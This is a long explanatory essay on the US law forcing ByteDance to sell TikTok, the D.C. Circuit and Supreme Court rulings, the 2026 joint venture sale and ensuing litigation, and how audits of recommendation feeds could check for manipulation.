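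CFIUS tried the same approach with TikTok, because ByteDance had built its American audience by buying another app, Musical.ly. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell, and ByteDance sued. Trump also tried to ban dealings with TikTok under an emergency-powers law, but two courts found that he had exceeded his authority. The Biden administration then negotiated with ByteDance for two years without reaching a deal, before Congress wrote its own law.

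### Which apps the law covers

The divestiture law applies to any "foreign adversary controlled application". The law names ByteDance and TikTok, so their apps qualify automatically. Any other app qualifies only if a foreign adversary controls the company behind it and the president decides that the company is a significant threat to national security. The president must give public notice and send Congress a public report at least 30 days before the decision.

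The foreign adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law treats a company as under their control if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It has its headquarters, main place of business or legal home in one of the four countries.
- People or companies from those countries together own at least 20 per cent of it, directly or indirectly.
- It is subject to the direction or control of such a person or company.

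A Norwegian family owns 70 per cent of Lantern, the imaginary video app. If a Chinese company bought 19 per cent, Lantern would still be below the 20 per cent ownership threshold. If a Russian fund then bought 1 per cent, the two stakes together would reach the threshold, and the law would treat Lantern as under foreign adversary control, even though the family could outvote both investors. It is less clear how the law would treat Lantern if the family sold no shares but moved the engineering contract from Brazil to Shenzhen. The new engineers could change the feed within minutes, but the family would still direct the company.

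The general route also covers only apps that let users create accounts, post material and see what others post, and that have more than a million monthly users. The law does not specify whether those users must be in the United States. The route excludes apps whose main purpose is product, business or travel reviews. The president had not used this route when the appeals court ruled in December 2024.

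The ban forbids app stores to distribute or update an app and hosting companies to provide its servers. It doesn't apply to the app's owner or users. According to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 123*, a company that breaks the ban can owe up to $5,000 for each American who used the app as a result. For all 170 million American users of TikTok, that would come to $850 billion. The attorney general enforces the law, so an administration can leave it unenforced by declining to sue, as the Trump administration did until the 2026 deal.

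A qualified divestiture lifts the ban, even after the deadline. *House Report 118-417* described a version of the bill that gave owners 180 days to sell. The final law gave them 270 days, which for TikTok meant until 19 January 2025, and let the president grant one extension of up to 90 days if a sale was making progress.

Foreign ownership can bring an app under the law, but selling the shares is not enough to exempt it. The president must determine that the sale ends foreign adversary control and leaves no continuing operational relationship over the algorithm or the data. If ByteDance sold every share but kept maintaining the ranking code under contract, the sale would not qualify.

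### Platforms' right to choose

Two months after the divestiture law passed, the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts, because legislators believed companies such as Facebook and YouTube were biased against conservatives. The court sent both cases back for further analysis, but its majority explained that selecting and arranging other people's posts is expression, and that a state may not override a platform's choices to produce the balance of opinion the state prefers.

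The ruling makes it hard to regulate a slanted feed directly. A law requiring feeds to be politically neutral would probably fail because officials would have to judge the mix of views. Limits on who may control a platform avoid that problem, at least as written.

The majority did not consider feeds that respond only to how users behave, without any editorial rules from the company. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that foreign ownership could complicate the analysis. The First Amendment protects an American company's editorial choices, but the court had held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. TikTok had elements of both, with an operating company in California and engineers in China.

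### The appeals court accepts both reasons

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users challenged the law under the First Amendment. Much of the argument was about how strictly the judges should review it. Under strict scrutiny, which courts apply to laws aimed at what people say, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would serve it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest need only be important, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

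The courts took different routes to the same result:

| | D.C. Circuit majority, December 2024 | Supreme Court, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the First Amendment apply? | Yes | Assumed, without deciding |
| Standard of review | Strict scrutiny, assumed without deciding | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Preventing Chinese access to data | Compelling, and enough to uphold the law | Important, and enough to uphold the law |
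| Preventing covert manipulation | Compelling, and enough to uphold the law | Not decided |

Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, rejected the government's claim that a foreign-owned company had no free-speech rights to assert. He reasoned that TikTok Inc. was an American company operating in America and that *Moody* protected its selection of videos.

On data, the judges relied partly on TikTok's own witnesses. Those witnesses had said that cutting off data-sharing with the rest of the company would make the American app uncompetitive, and that ByteDance would still receive some user data under the security agreement TikTok proposed in 2022.

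Ginsburg did not treat the government's lack of specific intelligence on manipulation as decisive. He found it "striking" that TikTok had never squarely denied manipulating content at Beijing's direction. Silence in a legal brief is weak evidence, but it counts for something here because the government had said in the same case that the company had censored content abroad.

Ginsburg also answered the charge that Congress wanted to suppress opinions it disliked, by saying that a new owner could show the same mix of videos and Americans could still share as much Chinese propaganda as they wished. Srinivasan added that Beijing might secretly promote anti-Chinese videos to create an impression of American hostility, and use it to justify something it already wanted to do. The law would prevent that too, so in his view it targeted control of the feed rather than any message.

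The judges had to consider whether anything short of a sale would have worked. TikTok proposed an agreement that would have put its American operations under a separate subsidiary, limited ByteDance's access to data, let Oracle inspect the source code and allowed the government to suspend the app in some circumstances. Officials rejected it because they could not monitor compliance and did not trust ByteDance to comply without monitoring. Judge Ginsburg deferred to that judgement. He also thought that giving the government the power to suspend a major platform would raise First Amendment problems of its own, which is a fair argument for a sale over supervision.

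### The Supreme Court relies on data

The Supreme Court heard *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland* (2025) on 10 January and unanimously upheld the law a week later, two days before the ban took effect. The unsigned opinion applied intermediate scrutiny because it found that the data concern would be the same whatever people posted.

TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to use the app for spying because it had better methods. The justices replied that Congress may act on reasonable predictions, particularly about national security, and that China had spent years building datasets on Americans. They did not need to find that China had ever taken data from TikTok.

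The harder question was the manipulation concern, which TikTok said "taint[ed]" the whole law. The court avoided ruling on it by concluding that Congress would have passed the same law over the data risk alone. It relied on the House report, which dealt overwhelmingly with data, and on the fact that no legislator disputed the data risk.

That conclusion is open to doubt. The bill's sponsor, Mike Gallagher, had publicly described it as a way to stop an adversary from controlling the information young Americans receive, and the law expressly forbids cooperation on the algorithm. The court answered the second point by noting that ByteDance trained its algorithm on American users' data and had declined to stop sending that data to China, so continued cooperation could mean that more of their data went there. This explains the clause well enough, but it does not show that 352 members of the House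 would have voted for a bill that was only about privacy.

The justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their decision, which rested on TikTok's size, the sensitivity of its data and its exposure to control by a foreign adversary. A law aimed at any other platform would need its own analysis.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the Court should have held, rather than assumed, that the First Amendment applied. She wrote that TikTok was engaged in expression when it selected videos and that its creators had a right to work with the publisher they preferred.

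Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the outcome. He wrote that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" since newspapers also make choices they don't explain. He had "serious reservations" about whether the law was neutral towards content, and was glad the court had refused to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see.

The danger to data persuaded Justice Gorsuch anyway, partly because it extended to people who had never used the app. If a user shared a contact list, TikTok could collect the names, photographs and other details of everyone on it, and a warning label would not protect those people. He also did not think criminal penalties for TikTok's American staff would deter Chinese agents. He was less sure that the law would work, because a determined adversary might simply replace one surveillance app with another.

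### Acting before there is proof

The strongest argument for the law is that the government may act too late if it waits for evidence. The D.C. Circuit had held in the China Telecom case that the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize", and it applied the same reasoning to TikTok. ByteDance's engineers could alter the feed, Chinese law could compel them to, and an FBI official told the court that users and investigators would find manipulation difficult or impossible to detect. The FBI also described a Chinese strategy of placing companies in the United States years before using them.

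To illustrate this reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a hostile state would use an app against the United States once every 20 years, and investigators would catch one use in five. A government that insisted on proof before acting would wait about a century on average, and by then the state would have used the app about five times.

However, a government would also see no evidence of misuse if nobody ever misused the app. The argument explains why a lack of proof is not reassuring, but it doesn't show how likely misuse is. Judging that requires other evidence, such as the laws that bind the owner, its record in other countries and its willingness to accept inspection. If no such evidence were required, the same reasoning would justify removing any owner from any platform.

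This argument is also more convincing for data than for manipulation. Officials can expose and stop manipulation once they discover it, although perhaps not before an election, but nobody can take data back from a foreign service. The Supreme Court relied on the stronger argument, the one about data, whatever it thought of Congress's motives.

### Is ownership only a proxy?

Critics object that the law punishes a company for its ownership rather than its conduct. It treats honest and dishonest Chinese owners alike, while an American owner may skew a feed, as Musk did, under the protection of *Moody*. Banning the harmful conduct itself would seem fairer.

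The government replied that it could not enforce such a ban. It doubted that even Oracle could adequately review TikTok's enormous code base, and believed China could exert influence through ordinary commercial features, such as promotion, in ways a code review would not reveal. It is much easier to check who owns a company's shares and where it has its headquarters. Foreign ownership is most useful as a proxy where the owner's home state can give secret orders that the owner has no legal way to refuse, which is truer of China than of most countries. An ownership test does not prevent a foreign government from bribing an employee, as Twitter's Saudi case showed.

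TikTok also argued that the law was a ban, because China would refuse to export the algorithm and so make a sale impossible. The appeals court answered that Beijing, not Congress, would be responsible for that. This may be right as constitutional law, but users would lose the app whoever was responsible.

### Does foreign propaganda work?

Even successful manipulation might not achieve much. "Propaganda does not work unless listeners want it to work," according to Lawfare's *The TikTok Law and the Foreign Influence Boogeyman*, an essay on the government's case. Platforms that push unwanted material lose users, and people mostly believe what already suits them. The essay cites a Facebook experiment in which 60 million people saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had voted. Their turnout was 0.4 per cent higher than that of people who saw no reminder, and a reminder without the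 pictures had no detectable effect.

Small average effects can still matter in a close election. The Facebook experiment produced an estimated 340,000 or so extra votes, mostly through people influencing one another. The later experiments on X and with Chinese influencers' videos also shifted opinions on particular issues. The objection also applies mainly to persuading people of something new. Someone who wants a subject forgotten only has to keep it out of the feed, and there is much less research on the effects of doing that.

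The Lawfare essay makes an exception for a false story released just before an election, when nobody has time to correct it. It argues that China is unlikely to try this, because a campaign broad enough to change the result would also be broad enough for people to notice, and would destroy trust in Chinese apps. The two sides disagree about whether manipulation can be large enough to matter and still stay hidden, as the government's case requires. The search studies of TikTok suggest that outsiders would struggle to prove even a fairly large bias, but they did not measure its effect on viewers.

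### One company, and plenty of other data

The law named a single company at a time when anyone could buy Americans' personal data. Congress also restricted data brokers in the same package, in what is now the U.S. Code's *Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries* chapter, but that dealt with only part of the problem.

The Supreme Court answered that Congress "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop". That is settled law, and no government could act if it had to solve everything at once. But the gaps also raise a question about motive. A weather app owned by another Chinese company could track millions of phones and remain outside the divestiture law, because its users don't post content for each other. The law's scope fits a concern about what Americans watch better than a concern about data, yet the justices relied on the data concern to uphold it.

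### India and Canada

Other governments have acted against TikTok without giving its owner the option of selling it instead. India used section 69A to block TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on 29 June 2020, two weeks after a deadly border clash between Indian and Chinese troops. The government cited the transfer of users' data abroad and made the ban permanent in January 2021. In November 2024, after a security review under its foreign investment law, Canada ordered TikTok to close its Canadian business but left the app available. Closing the business would have removed the staff whom Canadian authorities could most easily question, without changing who ran the feed or who could open users' records. TikTok challenged the order, and in January 2026 the Federal Court set it aside and sent the matter back to the industry minister for a new decision, which let the Canadian offices stay open in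 the meantime.

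## What changed when TikTok's US service passed to new owners?

ByteDance gave up its majority of TikTok's US service on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the deadline in the divestiture law. A new company based in Culver City, California, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC (the TikTok joint venture), has run the app for Americans since then. The law accepts a sale only if it ends Chinese control and leaves no working relationship over the algorithm or the data. Anyone can check most of the first condition from the ownership shares, but the second depends on engineers, contracts and access to systems, where there is less evidence and the two sides disagree.

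### Who owns the joint venture?

The largest holdings, as Caixin Global (2026) listed them, add up to 95 per cent, and smaller new investors have the rest.

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle, the US cloud company | 15% |
| Silver Lake, a US private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm | 15% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |
| Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors | 30.1% |
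| Other new investors | 5% |

Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX are the "managing investors". ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder (Yicai, *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*). ByteDance and affiliates of its existing investors together hold exactly half.

The joint venture describes itself as majority American-owned. Oracle, Silver Lake and the smaller new investors have at most 35 per cent between them, so the description is true only because American firms that had already invested in ByteDance, such as Susquehanna International Group and General Atlantic, also bought in. These firms gain when ByteDance does well.

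ByteDance's 19.9 per cent stake is just below the 20 per cent at which the law presumes foreign adversary control. The law adds together the stakes of all investors from adversary countries, so another such investor with 0.1 per cent would be enough to reach the threshold. The joint venture has published the names of the funds that bought shares, but those names don't show whose money is in the funds.

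The joint venture's board has seven directors, most of them American. They include executives from Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX and Susquehanna, and Shou Chew, who has one of the seven votes and still runs TikTok outside the US for ByteDance. The joint venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, was previously TikTok's head of operations and Chew's chief of staff.

### What ByteDance kept

ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture. The joint venture has promised to "retrain, test, and update" it on American users' data, inside Oracle's cloud and under Oracle's supervision.

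Retraining could mean keeping ByteDance's design and training the model from scratch, or adjusting the model ByteDance already trained. With the second method, some of what the model learned under ByteDance would carry over, including any bias. With either method, the feed may change less than people expect. American viewing habits also shaped the old recommendations, and Narayanan argued about Twitter that two algorithms trained on the same data tend to behave alike.

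ByteDance's American subsidiaries also kept advertising, e-commerce, marketing and "global product interoperability", which means keeping the American app compatible with TikTok elsewhere so that videos can cross borders. It is hard to run an advertising business without learning something about its viewers, but the law specifically forbids an agreement on data sharing.

Gordon (2026) writes in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the arrangement "looks a lot like a plan" ByteDance had proposed years before. ByteDance offered a similar security agreement in 2022, but officials rejected it because they could not monitor compliance. The 2026 deal adds new majority shareholders, but it doesn't make the code any easier to check.

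Critics on both sides of American politics objected to the deal. Burnham (2026), an analyst at the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, warned that ByteDance remained subject to Chinese security law and urged Congress to find out the terms of the algorithm licence. In a letter to the joint venture, the Office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the deal had kept the operational relationship the law was meant to end.

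### A year without enforcement

TikTok went offline in the United States on 18 January 2025, hours before the ban took effect, and came back after President-elect Trump promised more time. He signed an order delaying enforcement on his first day in office, another in April, another in June and two in September. The orders gave TikTok 75, 75, 90, 90 and 120 days, and in each Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law.

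The law allowed a single extension, and only if the president certified to Congress that the parties had already signed binding agreements for a sale. Trump did not do this, according to the investors and the former employee suing him in *Tan v. Trump*. He could hardly have done so, because the binding agreements date from December 2025, when Chew announced them to staff in a memo (Fortune, 2025).

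The Supreme Court upheld the law because of the danger to Americans' data, and the government then left those data within ByteDance's reach for another year. That suggests the administration did not consider the danger urgent. The delay is weak evidence about whether the danger was real, since any copying by an intelligence service would have been secret.

The delay also gave the president power over American companies. Apple, Google and Oracle were distributing or hosting an app that the law forbade them to support, and only a presidential promise protected them from the law's penalties.

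### Investors with ties to the president

The petitioners in *Tan v. Trump* argue that the president chose buyers who had enriched or supported him. Their lawyer, Brendan Ballou, set out the allegations in an amended petition attached to *Procedural Motions* (2026):

- Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, hosted a fundraiser for Trump at $100,000 a head.
- MGX used a cryptocurrency issued by the Trump family's company to make a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange.
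- Susquehanna's founder, Jeff Yass, gave $16 million to Trump's main political fund.
- General Atlantic's chief executive, William Ford, gave the same fund $1.25 million.

The petitioners say the investors paid $14 billion for a business that analysts had valued at $40–50 billion. The businessman Frank McCourt had offered $20 billion. His team says it learned in early 2025 that the vice president's office would not consider the bid, and that the White House, rather than ByteDance, would choose the buyer.

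The donations are easier to establish than the motive. Another possible explanation for the low price is that ByteDance kept the algorithm and the advertising and shopping businesses. Beijing might also never have allowed McCourt's higher offer. When the deal closed, Trump publicly thanked President Xi Jinping for "approving the Deal".

These explanations fit less easily with the government's fee for brokering the sale. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Trump administration was set to receive $10 billion, more than two-thirds of the price the petitioners cite. In April the joint venture hired a Republican lobbying firm whose team includes two former officials from Trump's first-term State Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok US Adds New Trio of Trump-Linked Lobbyists From Valcour* (2026).

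This means that the new owners have reasons to want the president's goodwill, but it doesn't show that anyone has biased the feed. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued that because the law had in effect let the president pick the owners, they would have to show that TikTok was not biased in his favour. He suggested that they welcome academic researchers and hire respected liberals.

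### The Justice Department's opinion

In 2022, before it passed the divestiture law, Congress banned TikTok from federal employees' work devices. The device ban covers TikTok and any successor developed or provided by ByteDance "or an entity owned by ByteDance Limited". On 16 July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the ban no longer applied.

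Its lawyers reasoned that the joint venture, not ByteDance, provides the app. They also thought ByteDance had not developed the current version, because the joint venture is retraining the algorithm. As for whether ByteDance "owned" the joint venture, they decided that in company law the word means having a controlling stake. They noted that people call Mark Zuckerberg the owner of Meta because his special shares let him control it, but nobody calls an ordinary Meta shareholder its owner.

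The Zuckerberg comparison is sensible but limited, and the argument about development is weaker. Retraining changes what a model has learned, but it doesn't mean the joint venture developed the app around the model or designed the algorithm.

The lawyers also relied on the divestiture law's 20 per cent threshold and treated a company below it as free of foreign adversary control. But the law also covers a company that someone from an adversary country directs or controls, so a 19.9 per cent holding doesn't by itself show that a company is free of such control. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026), a hostile commentary from a technology blog that had always opposed the TikTok ban, argued that on a plain reading the device ban still applied.

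The Office of Legal Counsel relied on a 6 March letter from AnnaLou Tirol, the joint venture's general counsel, for the facts. The office conceded that its reading of "owned" could be called into question if the facts did not show American control. Its conclusion therefore depends heavily on one letter from the company that benefits from it. Lying to the federal government is a crime, which gives Tirol a strong reason to be accurate, though not to volunteer anything unhelpful. The opinion does not mention that ByteDance owns the algorithm.

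In August the White House budget office withdrew its instructions enforcing the ban. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) ends with the sentence "TikTok may be used on government devices." Agencies can still forbid it for their own reasons, such as stopping staff from watching videos at work.

### The petition in *Tan v. Trump*

Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, two Californian software engineers who own shares in Google's and Facebook's parent companies, sued on 5 March 2026. About two weeks later a former ByteDance employee approached their lawyer. The court has let him join the case as "John Doe" because he has family in China and fears retaliation. His account does not contradict Tirol's letter as directly as it first appears to.

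| Subject | The joint venture's letter | The amended petition |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The joint venture retrains, tests and updates it | ByteDance owns it, and the joint venture has too few engineers to run the app without ByteDance's |
| User data | ByteDance's staff may not directly access or retrieve data from the secured US system | ByteDance's staff, some in China, help write searches of American data and often receive the results in aggregated form |
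| Independence | A separate company with a majority-American board | ByteDance supplies legal, human resources, privacy and audit staff, and the software for internal collaboration and expenses |
| New features | Outside experts audit privacy and security | ByteDance and the joint venture approve features together |

Both versions of the data arrangements could be true. If a joint venture employee runs a search that a ByteDance employee in Beijing helped to write, then emails the totals to Beijing, no one at ByteDance has "directly" retrieved anything. Those totals would help ByteDance test a feature but would be nearly useless for blackmail. However, the divestiture law bars a data-sharing agreement and makes no exception for aggregated data.

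The petitioners sometimes claim more than Doe's account supports. They say Reid's name, contact details and viewing history may have reached ByteDance, but the specific allegation concerns aggregated data. Doe also has a stake in the outcome. He lost his job, and he says the low sale price cut the value of his ByteDance shares.

The petitioners allege that the app Americans download has the same identification number in Apple's store as the app in Russia, Iraq and several other countries, and that both Apple and Google list a ByteDance subsidiary as its publisher. Outsiders can easily check this. It is good evidence that ByteDance still helps distribute the app, but weaker evidence about the feed, since one app can connect to different servers in different countries.

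The petitioners' best evidence comes from TikTok itself. When it challenged the divestiture law in May 2024, the company told the same court that moving all its source code to a new owner quickly would be "impossible as a technological matter". New engineers would need years to learn the code, it said, and would still need ByteDance's software tools, which the law prohibits. TikTok had an interest in exaggerating because it was arguing that the law amounted to a ban. But the sale came only 20 months later, and the company would have to explain how it solved the problem so fast.

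The court may never decide who is right. In May the government asked it to dismiss the case on grounds unrelated to ByteDance's role, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The government argued that shareholders cannot sue over a fall in the value of their company's stock and that the petitioners had missed a 90-day deadline.

The government counts the 90 days from 25 September 2025, when Trump announced a framework for the deal. The order he signed that day said the sale would qualify "once its implementation agreements are executed" and did not name the buyers. If that was the only decision a court could review, the president approved the sale before its terms were final, which is awkward for the government. The petitioners count from 22 January, which would put their filing well inside the limit.

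On 20 July the court left the motion to dismiss to the judges who will hear the whole case. It issued another order on 6 November, and the case was still open mid-month. No court has ruled on whether the joint venture and ByteDance have a forbidden relationship.

### The January outage

Users began complaining of censorship within days of the sale. They said TikTok was holding back videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Alex Pretti, one of the two people federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis that month. Some videos showed no views. Some people could not send private messages containing the word "Epstein", though others could. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an investigation, and many users downloaded rival apps.

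An Oracle spokesman told Michigan Public (2026) that a winter storm had cut the power at one of the company's data centres over the weekend, causing problems throughout the app.

Censorship should reduce the views of political videos but not recipes, while a power cut should reduce both. Benjamin Guinaudeau of Université Laval and seven colleagues looked for this difference in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* They followed more than 100,000 videos from 1 to 29 January, comparing posts on immigration enforcement, the two Minneapolis deaths, Trump and Epstein with posts on subjects such as food and the Oscars.

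Every category collapsed on the morning of 25 January, when users reported the outage, and recovered about 24 hours later, with political videos returning alongside the rest. Complaints about nonsensical feeds, including one from a user who got only videos in Russian, also fit a technical fault better than a deliberate change.

This is convincing evidence against a broad political purge that week, but it can't rule out something smaller. If TikTok had hidden 50 of the 100,000 videos, the total would have fallen by 0.05 per cent, and Guinaudeau and colleagues warned that a few removals would not show in the overall trends. They had no access to private messages, so they could not investigate the blocking of "Epstein". They also relied on public view counts, which don't show what the "For You" feed recommended to each user.

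The study also covers only the first week of the new ownership, including the outage. A TikTok spokeswoman said the algorithm had not changed since the investors took over, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). If so, the researchers examined ByteDance's algorithm under its new owners, and we can learn nothing about the retrained version from their result. Guinaudeau told the reporter that TikTok could say almost anything about its algorithm and "we can't verify it".

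The outage itself is poor evidence about the new owners. Oracle already hosted the American app before the sale, so the same storm could have knocked it out under ByteDance.

### Audits of a partisan tilt

Three sets of tests offer evidence on whether TikTok favours an American political party. Because of their dates, the results could easily be read as showing the effects of the sale.

| When | Who ran the US service | Test accounts | Result |
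|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 presidential race | ByteDance | 323 experiments | Skew towards Republican content |
| September 2025 | ByteDance | 8 accounts, each interested in one side | Each side received mostly its own videos, in similar numbers |
| January 2026 | ByteDance until the 22nd, then the joint venture | 4 accounts interested in both sides | Mostly left-leaning videos |

*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, the large audit in the first row, found that the feed moved accounts towards right-leaning videos even when researchers had trained them on left-leaning ones. Videos attacking the other party accounted for most of the skew.

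The other two rows come from *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026). The team, at a Slovak research institute, ran sock-puppet accounts through servers in the United States. Each account posed as an 18-to-24-year-old and first searched for videos on its assigned subject. It then scrolled the "For You" feed for up to an hour a day, using a language model to identify videos that matched its interests. It watched the matching videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest.

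In September 2025, eight accounts interested in American politics received 5,117 political videos in 15 days. Political videos soon made up 60 to 80 per cent of their feeds. The number of videos from an account's own side did not differ significantly between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts.

The January accounts liked videos from both sides. Over nine days, their feeds moved from about −0.7 to about −0.8 on a scale where −1 means all the political videos leaned left and +1 means all leaned right. If the scale is linear, the left-leaning share of political videos rose from about 85 to about 90 per cent.

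The first and last rows can't be compared, so they aren't evidence that TikTok swung from right to left as Trump's allies took over, which would be the opposite of what users feared. The accounts had different interests, the researchers used different methods, and the four January accounts ran in the month of the sale, possibly before it closed. The same team ran the September and January accounts, but an account that likes one side's videos can't be compared with one that likes both.

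The news had changed as well. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain the January result, and they counted any video opposing right-wing politics as left-leaning. After two people died in Minneapolis, many Americans were probably posting videos that met this definition. The four accounts liked everything political, so they would have liked many of these videos, and each like would have brought more of them.

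The January accounts provide a little evidence about the censorship complaints. Most of the videos they received were still political, so TikTok had not removed politics from the feed of a user who wanted it.

### The new privacy policy

When the joint venture took over, TikTok changed its US privacy policy to let the company collect users' precise locations, record what they do with its AI features, and share information outside TikTok. The petitioners say the app used to collect precise locations, but stopped after ByteDance employees used TikTok data to look for journalists' sources. They say ByteDance and the joint venture together approved bringing the feature back.

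A policy describes what a company may do, and an app can use a phone's GPS only if the owner agrees. GPS can place someone in a particular building, far more precisely than an IP address can. The Honduran roofer in Texas who is hiding from immigration officers would therefore have a reason to refuse.

The sale was supposed to make Americans' data safer, and it may have done so with respect to China, if the joint venture's letter is accurate. But TikTok may now have more data to hand over to the US government. *Carpenter* would probably require prosecutors to get a warrant for a long record of a user's locations, though not if an agency could buy that record from a data broker.

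### How far control moved

Ownership changed the most. ByteDance used to own the whole American service. It now owns a fifth of the company that runs the service, and it can no longer choose most of that company's board. It still fully owns the subsidiaries that sell advertisements and run TikTok's shop for American users.

Operational control is now divided, and *Tan v. Trump* is a dispute over how. If officials in Beijing told a ByteDance engineer to suppress a subject in American feeds, the engineer would have to hide the instruction in software that ByteDance licenses or maintains. The instruction would also have to remain effective after retraining and get past Oracle's review. That is harder than editing the feed directly. But in 2024 the US government doubted that even Oracle could properly review so much code, and nothing in the published terms explains why Oracle could do so now.

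A director or investor in the joint venture could manipulate the feed more easily. The September order put content moderation and the operation of the algorithm under the joint venture, so its managers could rewrite a filter or add a multiplier without ByteDance's help. The divestiture law would not stop them, and *Moody* would probably protect their choices. The sale has made manipulation on Beijing's behalf harder, but it has also given a new group the means to manipulate the feed for their own ends. Nobody has shown that either group has done so.

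The transfer changed legal jurisdiction least. Chinese law no longer applies to the company that holds American users' records, provided that nobody in China can open them, but it still applies to ByteDance, which owns the algorithm. Trump thanked Xi, which implies that the licence needed Beijing's approval. If it did, Beijing could presumably press ByteDance to withhold updates or end the licence, though outsiders can't tell how much damage that would do without seeing the terms.

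The US government's demands on TikTok's US service now go to the new owners. The government gained no new legal power over the service, because American law already covered it. ByteDance had spent years fighting the government in court, whereas the new owners got the app with the president's help, and there is no public record yet of them refusing him anything.

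## Can audits and rules of conduct do what a change of owner is meant to do?

The sale gave TikTok's American users new owners to trust but very little they could check for themselves. A government could instead leave ownership unchanged, set rules for every platform, and have auditors check whether the platforms follow them.

### When is trust in an operator warranted?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that societies should want well-placed trust rather than simply more trust. Trust in a platform's operator is well placed, or warranted, if users have reasons to expect good conduct and outsiders can discover bad conduct and punish it heavily enough to matter. Reasons to expect good conduct include the operator's record, its commercial interests and staff who could refuse a bad order.

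Most people couldn't name their bank's largest shareholders. They leave their money there because inspectors examine the bank's books and can close it, and because a state guarantee covers most deposits if the bank fails anyway.

Discovering manipulation is not enough if no one can punish it. The press found out about Musk's thousandfold boost to his own tweets within days, but no American regulator had the power to penalise him for it.

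Public opinion is a poor guide to whether a platform deserves trust, and it doesn't closely follow who owns the platform. In a *Washington Post* and Schar School poll in 2021, 72 per cent of American internet users had little or no trust in Facebook to handle their personal information responsibly. The figure was 63 per cent for Chinese-owned TikTok and 60 per cent for Instagram. Nationality matters more to the answers when pollsters ask about governments rather than companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in 2024, 58 per cent of Americans agreed that the Chinese government used TikTok to influence American opinion.

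The Pew Research Center found that support for banning TikTok fell from 50 per cent of American adults in March 2023 to 34 per cent two years later. Among Republicans it fell from 60 to 39 per cent. ByteDance owned TikTok throughout, and the evidence about its conduct had, if anything, become more damaging. But Donald Trump had gone from trying to ban the app to promising to save it. These polls were taken before the 2026 sale, so they can't show whether Americans trust the new owners more.

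### What each kind of audit can see

| Audit | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source code review | The ranking formula and any favouritism written into it | Models, labels and settings stored elsewhere; whether the company runs this code |
| Inspection of trained models and live settings | The weights, multipliers and filters in force, and who changed them | Whatever the company keeps from the inspectors |
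| Sock-puppet accounts | How the feed responds to one behaviour when everything else is equal | What real people see; what happened inside the company |
| Donated data | What real users saw | What the feed withheld; people unlike the volunteers |
| Platform-run experiments | What a change in ranking causes among millions of users | Questions the company prefers not to ask |

A code review would miss a multiplier stored in a settings file. To find it, inspectors would need access to the live system, and preferably to the log of past changes, since someone could remove the multiplier just before an inspection. A trained model is harder to inspect because it is a large table of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Inspectors have to test it, for example by giving it two videos that differ only in subject and comparing its predictions.

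Researchers can run sock-puppet accounts without the company's permission, which is why so much of the evidence about TikTok comes from them. But Kaplan and colleagues point out that most audits have used the website, while about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices. They built tools to test the phone app because nobody had established that it behaves like the website. A company could also treat suspected test accounts differently. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until it ended.

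In data donation, researchers ask volunteers for copies of their viewing histories, which European law entitles users to request. In 2024 Savvas Zannettou and colleagues used this method to study 9.2 million video views, but the views came from 347 people, and people who volunteer their viewing histories may not be typical.

Companies are best placed to run experiments, since they can change the ranking for a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. They also choose what to study and can decide whether to publish the results. Meta's 2020 election studies were unusual because outside academics took part.

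All five methods examine a system that keeps changing. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither a single inspection nor managers' assurances can establish that a recommender system is compliant. For example, auditors who examine a system in March learn little about a filter added in April.

### How many videos does it take to notice a small change?

Suppose videos about Taiwan make up 2 per cent of a feed, and someone quietly cuts them to 1.5 per cent. That removes a quarter of the coverage, but a user who watches 200 videos would see three of them instead of four.

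Researchers who compare a sample from before the change with one from after it need enough videos to tell the fall from chance. By convention, they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change (the test's "power"). These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) ÷ (0.02 − 0.015)²

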